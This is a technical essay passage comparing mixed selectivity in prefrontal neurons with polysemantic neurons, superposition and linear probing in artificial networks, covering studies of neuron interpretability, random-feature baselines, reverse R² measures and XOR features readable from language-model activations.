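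Changing the arrangement of responses within one area would separate these explanations. Ruff and colleagues ran some sessions in which all parts of the ring paid equally. In those sessions, when the direction of motion and the stimulated site's preferred direction were more than 150 degrees apart, stimulating MT occasionally made the monkeys choose one or the other. This never happened in the main experiment. MT was at the same stage of processing in both versions of the task, so its stage cannot explain the change. If recordings showed that the arrangement of MT's responses had also changed, the case for geometry would be considerably stronger.

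## Do artificial neurons mix variables in the same way?

Decoding a variable from the prefrontal cortex is weak evidence that the region represents it, because prefrontal neurons mix task variables nonlinearly and in many different ways. Researchers also decode variables from artificial neural networks, where they have had similar trouble saying what single neurons respond to. The argument about the brain applies to these networks only if artificial neurons mix variables in a similar way.

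An artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies an activation function to the total, for example one that replaces negative totals with zero. Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that passes from layer to layer. Each layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose units each apply the activation function to a weighted sum of these numbers. The MLP then adds the result back to the stream. In this research, "neuron" usually means one of these MLP units.

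### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation has been superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines this as representing more features than a network has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog". Each feature has its own direction in the network's activity. A space has only as many perpendicular directions as dimensions, so some features' directions must overlap. A decoder for one feature then also picks up part of the features that overlap with it, which is called interference.

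Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Suppose two neurons have activities *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*, where *x* and *y* are unrelated features. Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions for *x* and *y* are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other. In the terms used for prefrontal cells, these neurons have linear mixed selectivity.

### Three features in two dimensions

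Shi and colleagues give a small example of superposition that shows how it differs from nonlinear mixing. Three features share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. To read a feature, a decoder measures how far the activity extends along that feature's direction.

If only the first feature is present, the three measurements are 1, −½ and −½, so a threshold of ¼ classifies all three features correctly. If the first two are present, the measurements are ½, ½ and −1, and the threshold still works. If all three are present, their directions cancel and the activity is the same as when none is present, so no decoder can tell these two cases apart. But if each feature independently occurs in 1 percent of inputs, all three occur together in only one input in a million, so the network can store the extra feature with very few errors.

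This is an additive code, so a linear decoder cannot read out the XOR of two features. The table compares three arrangements of the same three features. These features have eight combinations, which can be given binary labels in 256 ways.

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Linearly separable labellings |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition, with directions 120 degrees apart | 2 | 38 |
| One neuron per feature | 3 | 104 |
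| One neuron per feature, plus one for each of the four possible interactions | 7 | 256 |

Superposition fits many features into few dimensions, which makes their combinations harder to decode, whereas nonlinear mixing makes combinations of a few variables easier to decode by spreading them over many dimensions. Shi and colleagues make the same distinction. They describe superposition in terms of how many features a decoder can recover from a layer of a given width, and the proposed advantage of mixed selectivity in terms of the dimensionality of the population's activity across conditions.

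The two ideas also involve different kinds of variables. Superposition works best when most features are absent most of the time. If the three features in the plane were each present half the time, all three would occur together in one input out of eight, and the arrangement would be much less useful. But in the monkey experiments, every trial has some picture and some rule.

### Where a network gains dimensions

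The activation function can add dimensions, which weighted sums alone cannot do. Suppose two features, *x* and *y*, are each 0 or 1. A neuron that computes *x* + *y* − 1 and replaces negative values with zero is active only when both are 1. Its activity is *xy*, like that of the extra neuron that made the monkey's correct action readable. Neurons with other weights and thresholds respond to other combinations.

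The MLP can then combine these neurons into *x* + *y* − 2*xy*, the XOR of the two features, and add it to the residual stream along a new direction. The stream then carries one more feature in the same number of dimensions. A network can therefore expand its activity in the MLP and compress it in the stream.

Linsefors (2026) predicts this division in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and partly because the stream has a much greater need for compression. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) agree in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that features interfere as they pass through the stream. They differ from Linsefors mainly over the MLP neurons, which they regard as polysemantic, with each contributing to several features depending on the context.

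Superposition also assumes that features correspond to directions, which is only partly true. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists exceptions such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) added chosen directions to a model's activity to steer its behaviour. Two directions that each steered the model towards one task could, when added together, steer it towards an unrelated task. Later layers must therefore respond to the combination in a way that the separate effects do not predict. This is an interaction, although the experiment produced it with artificial activity.

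### How many jobs a neuron has

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most artificial neurons are much easier to understand than the field had assumed. Cammarata's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood.

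Earlier figures were far lower. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small language model on a 14-point scale of interpretability, and the median neuron got zero. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the increase since then to better tools and newer models. In the image network InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After the architecture was changed, but not the size or training data, 99 to 100 percent were. If this holds more widely, particular designs and weak tools caused much of the apparent mixing, not a shortage of neurons.

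Cammarata also proposes that many seemingly unrelated responses develop from one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

As Cammarata acknowledges, the 90 percent figure depends on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one job. It also can't be compared with the prefrontal figures, because a neuron with one job can still count as mixed. Like the monkey's "release" neuron, a neuron that detects "do it yourself" has one job, but an experimenter who treated each word as a separate variable would classify its selectivity as nonlinear and mixed.

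Researchers could make the opposite mistake about the cortex. Some prefrontal neurons in the 2013 analysis responded to combinations that look arbitrary, but the monkeys saw only four pictures. For an artificial neuron, researchers can search billions of words to find what activates it most strongly. If they could search a comparable range of a monkey's experiences, some of the strange prefrontal neurons might turn out to have simpler descriptions.

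In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested such descriptions more systematically, using automated research agents to describe neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because most random passages have nothing to do with the description. In a harder test, the second model used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulation recovered 73 percent of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. Most neurons had one role or one overwhelmingly important role, but some were polysemantic.

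### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have a single effect. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its current activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpreted these contributions and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

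One neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs have this output in common, but a researcher who looked only at the inputs might call the neuron polysemantic. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This figure excludes neurons that do different jobs at different times, for example one job when their activation is positive and another when it is negative.

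Facts were more widely distributed, so researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that some computations need relatively few neurons. About 100 were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject.

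Prefrontal recordings show when a neuron fires but not what it contributes to later cells. Like the "John" neuron, a prefrontal cell with a puzzling mixture of responses might have one consistent effect on later cells, and neither a test for interactions nor a decoder would detect it.

### Separate functions in mixed neurons

A network's functions can be separable even when its single neurons mix variables. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks like those used in neuroscience. They then compared two tasks that require different computations: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger.

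For each task, the researchers looked for a part of the network whose removal would impair that task and spare the other. They searched first for separate groups of neurons, then for separate sets of perpendicular directions, then for sets of directions that did not have to be perpendicular. They used an index to measure how selective the damage was across the two tasks, with 0 meaning no selective effect overall.

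In networks with tanh activation, which allows both positive and negative activity, the index was 0.00 for groups of neurons, 0.37 for perpendicular directions and 0.47 for directions at other angles. In networks with softplus activation, which allows only positive activity, it was between 0.59 and 0.73 for all three. The tanh networks therefore had partly separate functions, but these could not be found by grouping neurons. The researchers also separated content from style in image models and grammar from meaning in language models. In those models, they mainly tested whether each set of directions grouped similar examples together, which is weaker evidence about function than removing the directions.

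By the same reasoning, a prefrontal cortex full of mixed cells could still keep two tasks largely separate. The choice of activation function is a less reliable guide to the cortex. The softplus networks had the specialised neurons, even though they look like the closer match to the cortex because firing rates, like softplus outputs, cannot be negative. Something else must explain why prefrontal neurons mix as much as they do.

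Finding separate functions also does not establish the dimensionality of the activity. Rotating the axes changes which neurons appear mixed, but not the number of dimensions or which dichotomies a linear decoder can separate.

### Clean neurons and many dimensions

A population can also be high-dimensional when each neuron responds to only one thing. If 1,000 neurons each respond to a different phrase, each neuron is easy to describe, yet a linear decoder could read out any grouping of the phrases. By contrast, if 1,000 neurons each add up the same two variables in different proportions, they would all look mixed, but their activity would lie in a plane.

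In practice, language models use many neurons at once. Tigges and colleagues studied a model that sends each token through only some of its groups of neurons, called experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the selected experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to stay within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

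These are counts of neurons across all layers, not of dimensions, and neurons with similar jobs would add fewer dimensions than their number suggests. Still, the counts give no reason to expect a large model's activity to be low-dimensional just because its neurons are easy to describe. The activation functions make the responses nonlinear, and having neurons with thousands of different jobs makes them diverse. An MLP layer can therefore meet both requirements of the argument about the prefrontal cortex, even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron in it.

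## What a linear probe shows about an artificial network

A linear probe is a linear decoder trained on the activations of an artificial network. Researchers run the network on labelled inputs, record one layer's activity, and fit weights that predict the labels. In an influential study first posted in 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained a linear classifier on each layer of several image-recognition networks. Image classes became easier to separate linearly in deeper layers, as Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) recount in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*.

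Other researchers soon used probes to extract syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length from language networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that this work produced a rich catalogue of the information present in activations, but that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from its presence. Neuroscientists face the same question about the prefrontal cortex.

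### Control tasks

A probe with enough adjustable weights can learn a task from its training labels, even if the network's representations contribute little. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed measuring this effect with control tasks, which became the first widely used safeguard against it.

Suppose a probe predicts the part of speech of each word in a sentence. For the control task, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might always have label 3 and "run" label 17. The network cannot have learned these labels, so the probe can only succeed by memorizing which label goes with which word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If it gets 95 percent of the parts of speech and 90 percent of the random labels right, its selectivity is only 5 percentage points, and its high accuracy on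 the real task is weak evidence that the network represents grammar.

Control tasks resemble the arbitrary groupings that neuroscientists decode from prefrontal neurons. In both cases, the researcher measures how often a decoder succeeds with labels that there is no reason to expect the system to represent. The probe is also tested on new occurrences of familiar words, much as a decoder is usually tested on new trials of familiar conditions.

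Researchers disagree about what kind of probe to use. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the case for linear probes, which is much like the case for linear decoders in neuroscience. Some researchers instead prefer the most powerful probe available, because a weak one can miss information.

Even a linear probe can memorize a lot if the layer is wide. If 1,000 words produce affinely independent activations, the probe can sort them into any two groups, so keeping it simple doesn't prevent memorization.

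### What a wide random network offers a probe

In 2007, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published a result about random features that makes this precise. Imagine a network whose units have random connection strengths that nobody has trained. For an input *x*, a unit with random settings *ω* has activity *ψ*(*x*, *ω*). Suppose that some property of the input, *z*(*x*), equals a weighted average over every unit that could have been drawn:

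*z*(*x*) = average over *ω* of *β*(*ω*)*ψ*(*x*, *ω*)

where *β*(*ω*) is the weight on a unit with settings *ω*. The properties that fit this equation, with weights whose average square is finite, make up the function space that matches the random units. (Mathematicians call it a reproducing kernel Hilbert space.)

A real network has only *d* units, which are a random sample of the possible ones. A linear probe can give each of them its weight from the equation:

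*ẑ*(*x*) = (1/*d*) Σ *β*(*ω*ᵢ)*ψ*(*x*, *ω*ᵢ)

This estimates the full average from a sample, as an opinion poll does, so the error shrinks as the sample grows. If no unit's activity exceeds *K* in size and the average squared weight is *R*², the expected squared error with *d* units is at most *K*²*R*²/*d*. With *K* = 1 and *R* = 2, 400 units keep it at or below 0.01. A linear probe on a wide enough random network can therefore approximate any property in the matching function space, even though the network has learned nothing about that property.

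A linear probe needs only modest weights to read out smooth properties of the input, but a property that changes abruptly or in a complicated way may need enormous weights or lie outside the function space. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe could tell cats from dogs in an untrained network of practical size. It also proves only that suitable weights exist, and a researcher with few examples might not find them.

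### Predicting the activations from the factors

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (October 2026), Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt tested how much this matters at realistic widths. They began with a simulation in which each input depended on two factors, numbers drawn at random from a square. A fixed set of 256 random cosine waves turned the factors into a scrambled input, which passed through a small network. One version of the network kept its random weights, and the researchers trained another to report the factors through a linear readout.

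A probe's forward *R*² is the share of the variance in the factors that it predicts. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. In the random network, forward *R*² rose with width and was close to 1 by about 100 units. Above that width, it could not be used to tell the random network from the trained one.

The researchers then reversed the prediction and calculated reverse *R*², the share of the variance in the activations that a linear function of the factors explains. Suppose a layer's activity varies equally along 100 independent directions, two of which carry the factors while the other 98 carry unrelated signals. A probe can decode both factors perfectly, so forward *R*² is 1, but the factors explain only 2 percent of the variance in the activity, so reverse *R*² is 0.02.

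In the random network, reverse *R*² levelled off near 0.2. In the trained network, it was 0.78, or 0.99 when training also penalized large weights. Forward *R*² was 1.00 with or without the penalty. The penalty probably raises reverse *R*² because a readout needs large weights to recover a factor from a direction along which activity hardly varies. Penalizing large weights therefore favors activity that varies strongly with the factors.

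Kutluozen and colleagues call a network a linear world model of some factors if linear combinations of those factors account for most of the variance in its activity. In the trained network, the activations for all points of the square formed a nearly flat sheet. The sheet was curved in the random network, but a probe could still decode the factors without using the curvature.

They propose two further tests. The first, spectral concentration, measures whether the directions with the largest variance follow the factors. They take as many principal components as there are factors, rescale them to equal variance, and average the share of each component's variance that the factors explain. In the second test, they train a probe under one set of conditions and test it under another, which they relate to cross-condition generalization in neuroscience.

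Only reverse *R*² clearly separated the trained and random networks at every width. With 1,024 units, the random network's spectral concentration reached 0.71, and a probe fitted to its activity on the middle of the square worked almost as well near the edges as the same kind of probe did in the trained network. A wide random network can therefore come fairly close to passing a generalization test, at least when the new inputs are similar to the old ones.

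*Beyond Decodability* (2026) also proposes predicting activations from features, partly because probe accuracies are hard to compare. If one probe identifies the speaker from a speech model's activations and another identifies the speech sound, their accuracies don't show which feature matters more in the activations. Predicting the same activations from both features puts the features on a common scale and makes it easier to account for correlations between them.

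### Six vision transformers and their untrained copies

Kutluozen and colleagues next applied their tests to six pretrained vision transformers, which are image networks with an architecture similar to a language model's. They generated cartoon scenes of four people and two animals, whose positions supplied 12 factors. Each arrangement could appear in an underwater or a Western style. They compared each network with an untrained copy that had random weights.

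| Measure | Pretrained networks | Untrained copies |
|---|---|---|
| Forward *R*² | 0.86–0.91 | 0.45–0.74 |
| Reverse *R*² | 0.17–0.26 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Reverse *R*² as a share of its maximum | 0.26–0.38 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.21–0.27 | 0.02–0.04 |
| Correlation with true positions in the other style | 0.26–0.48 | 0.02–0.31 |

The maximum in the third row is the share of variance in the 12 largest principal components, since 12 factors cannot linearly explain more than that.

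Training made a clear difference, much larger for reverse *R*² than for forward *R*², but the pretrained networks were still far from being linear world models of these positions. Within one family, the probe predicted positions better from the largest network than from the smallest (0.91 against 0.86), but positions explained less of the largest network's variance (0.17 against 0.26). The researchers don't expect a general-purpose network to be a strict linear world model of a few chosen factors, because it has many other things to encode.

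The untrained copies are a useful baseline only if their probes are fitted well. With a fixed penalty on large weights, the forward *R*² of one untrained network was 0.33. When the researchers chose the penalty by cross-validation, *R*² rose to 0.66. Untrained activations vary much less than trained ones, so a probe needs larger weights to read them. The fixed penalty therefore made training look more important than it was.

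A linear probe on the pixels of shrunken images, an even simpler baseline, reached a forward *R*² of 0.995, higher than on any of the six networks. The information was already in the input, as it is when a decoder reads two pictures from the retina. Reverse *R*² for the pixels was 42 percent of their maximum, a higher percentage than for the pretrained networks in the table. A good score on either measure can therefore come from the images themselves.

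The effect was stronger with simpler pictures, each showing one object against a plain background. On two standard sets of such images, one network had a reverse *R*² of 0.61 and 0.67 before training and 0.09 and 0.11 after. Position, size and colour account for much of the variation between these images, so a random network that stays close to its input scores well. Some comparisons reversed when the researchers encoded the factors differently. They don't take a high score as proof of a linear world model, though they do count a low score as evidence against one.

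A low reverse *R*² isn't evidence that a feature is unimportant. A feature that appears in 1 percent of inputs has about one twenty-fifth of the variance of an equally strong feature that appears in half of them. If a language model has thousands of rare features, each may explain almost none of the activity and still change the output whenever it appears. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures undercount such features.

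### Trained layers can preserve less

Spiridonov and colleagues used random weights as a baseline for measuring how much of a layer's input a decoder could recover from its output. In 13 trained image-recognition networks, they replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random ones and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct small patches of that layer's input.

In 10 of the 13 networks, the trained layers preserved less of their input on average than the random ones. Most differences were small, and the average differences ranged from −0.103 to +0.039 on the *R*² scale. The researchers also copied single properties of the trained layers onto random weights. Making random units as rarely active as the trained ones lowered recovery of the input in all 13 networks.

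These random layers received input from trained earlier layers, so they don't show what an entirely untrained network would preserve. Recovering the whole input is also different from reading one variable, since a layer that discards the background of a photograph may make the animal in it easier to identify. But the results show that a layer can preserve plenty of information without learning to, and that training may remove some of it.

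### Reading XORs from a language model

The closest parallel to the prefrontal XOR results comes from Sam Marks's forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024). Marks set out to disprove another researcher's suggestion that if a linear probe can read two features from a language model, it can often read their XOR too, even when the model has no obvious use for it. No linear decoder can read an XOR from an additive code, so a probe that succeeded would show that the model had combined the features nonlinearly.

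Marks gave the model Llama-2-13B about 3,000 true and false statements about where cities are. Half of them contained the word "not", and each began with either "Alice:" or "Bob:". A linear probe on the activations at the final full stop could read the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" with almost perfect accuracy on held-out statements, although there is no obvious reason for the model to compute it.

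This accuracy is well above 75 percent, the most a linear decoder can reach on an XOR in an additive code. Testing on held-out data was essential because the layer had 5,120 units and the training set had only about 2,400 statements.

The XOR was much fainter than the features it combined. The presence of "not" was visible in the first principal component and the name in the third, but the XOR began to appear only from about the sixth. It was still easy to decode, like the monkey's correct action in the invented example with a very small third axis.

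### Why the XOR is there

One explanation is that random nonlinear mixing produces XORs by accident, as it could in the cortex. Marks tested this by shuffling the model's weights, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the weights' values. A probe could still read the name and the word "not", but its accuracy on their XOR was no better than the 75 percent baseline. So in this case, a wide network with nonlinear units was not enough to make the XOR readable. In a commenter's small experiment with random networks, XORs were readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature.

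Another commenter suggested that a trained model computes each feature slightly differently depending on which others are present, because the same components help compute several features. Let *x* be the name and *y* the presence of "not", and write the activations as *a* + *bx* + *cy* + *dxy*, as for the neurons. Any consistent change in how the model encodes the name when "not" is present makes *d* nonzero. If the noise is small enough, a probe can then read the XOR, even though it is only a side effect of how the model computes other features.

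Marks leaned towards a related idea, that a probe can add up many useful features that each correlate weakly with some combination of the name and "not". A fourth possibility is that early layers compute many combinations in advance because later layers may use some of them, much as the prefrontal cortex has been proposed to keep a reserve for future tasks. If so, useless combinations should become harder to decode in models trained to be compact, much like the width of the shape did while monkeys learned the XOR rule.

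*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) studies a network small enough to analyse completely. The network had 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, three of which were on at a time. It was trained to compute, for every pair of inputs, whether both were on. Each neuron gave every input one of two weights, one positive and one negative, in no apparent pattern. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fell into four groups according to the signs of the two weights. These groups responded differently enough for a linear readout to recover any function of the pair, including XOR, which the network was not trained to compute.

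When Newgas fixed the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the pattern of readout weights was similar, so random mixing was enough to produce it in this small network. The shuffled language model may have given a different result because features in a language model pass through many layers before they reach the final full stop, while Newgas's inputs fed directly into the random neurons.

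XORs are not linearly readable in every model or layer. One commenter tried to repeat the result with a different model, using the XOR of the name and the sentiment of a product review, and reached at most 75 percent accuracy, but had low confidence in this result. Another commenter, using the small model Pythia-70m, exceeded 75 percent only in the last layer.

A network trained on the board game Othello is another exception. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99 percent accuracy, but distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. A piece's colour is the XOR of whose piece it is and whose turn it is. Since the probes read this XOR poorly, the claim that language models and similar networks carry the XOR of any two readable features is too strong.

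### Using a probe on new data

Readable XORs can make a probe trained on one data set fail on another. Suppose that *x* is whether a statement is true, *y* is whether it contains "not", and no training statement contains "not". The probe can then rely on either *x* or the XOR of *x* and *y*, because they are identical on the training statements, but they are opposites on statements that do contain "not".

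The size of this effect depends on the strength of the XOR signal. Suppose that true and false statements differ by 1 along an axis for *x* and by *s* along a perpendicular axis for the XOR, with equal noise along both. The best probe weights the two axes by 1 and *s*, so its average outputs for true and false training statements differ by 1 + *s*². On statements with "not", the XOR part reverses and the difference is 1 − *s*². If *s* = 1, the difference is zero and the probe performs at chance, which is the case Marks worried about. If *s* = 0.5, the difference falls from 1.25 to 0.75, and if *s* = 0.1, it falls only from 1.01 to 0.99.

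A weak XOR signal can still make the probe fail if the noise along its axis is also small. When *s* = 0.1 and the XOR axis has one-tenth as much noise as the other axis, the best probe gives the XOR axis ten times as much weight. Both axes then contribute equally, and the probe fails completely on statements with "not".

Newgas offers a reason why probes often generalize anyway. In the small network, a probe needs weights on the four groups of neurons that are about 2.4 times as large overall to read an XOR as to read a single input. Researchers usually penalize large weights when they fit a probe, so the probe will tend to favour the feature itself over an XOR. For some choices of penalty and network, though, it can favour the XOR.

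Marks's results are consistent with this. A truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" worked on those beginning with "Bob:", but probes transferred much less well from statements without "not" to statements with it. Negation is a harder case because the XOR of a sentence's truth and the presence of "not" has a meaning. It is whether the claim without "not" is true, which a model may well need to work out first. For example, "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar" is true, but the claim without "not" is false.

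*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) separates a general truth direction from its interaction with negation by using each fact in four forms, true and false, with and without negation. The direction from false to true is *b* without negation and *b* + *d* with it. The average of these two directions is the general truth direction, and their difference is the interaction *d*, which makes a probe's output depend on negation.

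*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares these directions across layers. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variance, and the general direction about 10 percent. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated. A probe fitted in an early layer to statements without "not" would therefore tend to give the wrong answer for statements containing it, although the same method might work well a few layers later. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that generalization depends more on the language model than on the probe. However, it counts any performance above chance as successful generalization, so a probe that meets this standard may still be too inaccurate to rely on.

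Training on more varied data helps, because truth can be distinguished from this XOR when the data include statements with and without "not". But 1,000 features have 499,500 pairs, and nobody can vary all of them. A researcher who wants to use a probe on a new kind of text needs to test it on that kind of text, since the probe can fail there despite high accuracy on held-out examples from the original data set.

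### How far the parallel with the cortex goes

The argument about the prefrontal cortex is stronger for artificial networks in some ways and weaker in others. The brain may have no neuron that receives all the inputs a decoder combines, whereas each MLP neuron in a language model receives the entire residual stream. Any variable that a linear probe can read from the stream is therefore available to the next layer in one step, although models usually rescale the stream first.

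A model produces its next-token scores by applying a linear map to the stream, and its attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, also uses linear maps. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) prove that if the model reads a feature through such a map, the relevant information must lie in the same set of directions in every context. This helps to explain why linear probes so often succeed with features that a model uses, but it doesn't show that the model uses every feature a linear probe can read.

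Probing data sets also often contain far more distinct inputs than a monkey experiment has conditions. A linear probe on a layer of 5,120 units can typically fit random labels for only about 10,000 points in general position, so it could fit almost none of the possible labellings of 100,000 sentences. A probe trained on random labels also cannot predict the labels of new sentences better than chance. If a probe succeeds on a large and varied set of new sentences, the labels must be systematically related to the activations.

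However, a dataset can contain many sentences but few conditions. Marks's statements named many cities, but the XOR depended on only four combinations of a name and the word "not". High accuracy on thousands of sentences therefore rules out that the probe merely fit arbitrary labels to individual sentences, but it doesn't show whether the probe found a feature the model uses or a by-product of a few other features. Researchers can check by probing the same activations for combinations that the model has no apparent reason to compute.

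A failed linear probe, like a failed decoder, doesn't show that the information is absent. Superposition can prevent a linear probe from detecting a feature, and a network may use information in a form that isn't linear. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97 and gave it a nonlinear output stage instead of the usual linear one. In some runs, the network was right about 95 percent of the time, while a linear probe on the same activations was right only about 20 percent of the time.

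To show that a network uses a variable, researchers have to change the network's activations and measure the effect on its output. They can do this far more precisely than in a monkey's brain, because they can set every unit to any value. One method removes the information a probe relies on, such as a word's part of speech, and tests whether the model gets worse at its task. Another shifts the activations along the direction a probe has found. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes such experiments on the Othello network, in which changing the encoded board showed that the network's moves depended on it.
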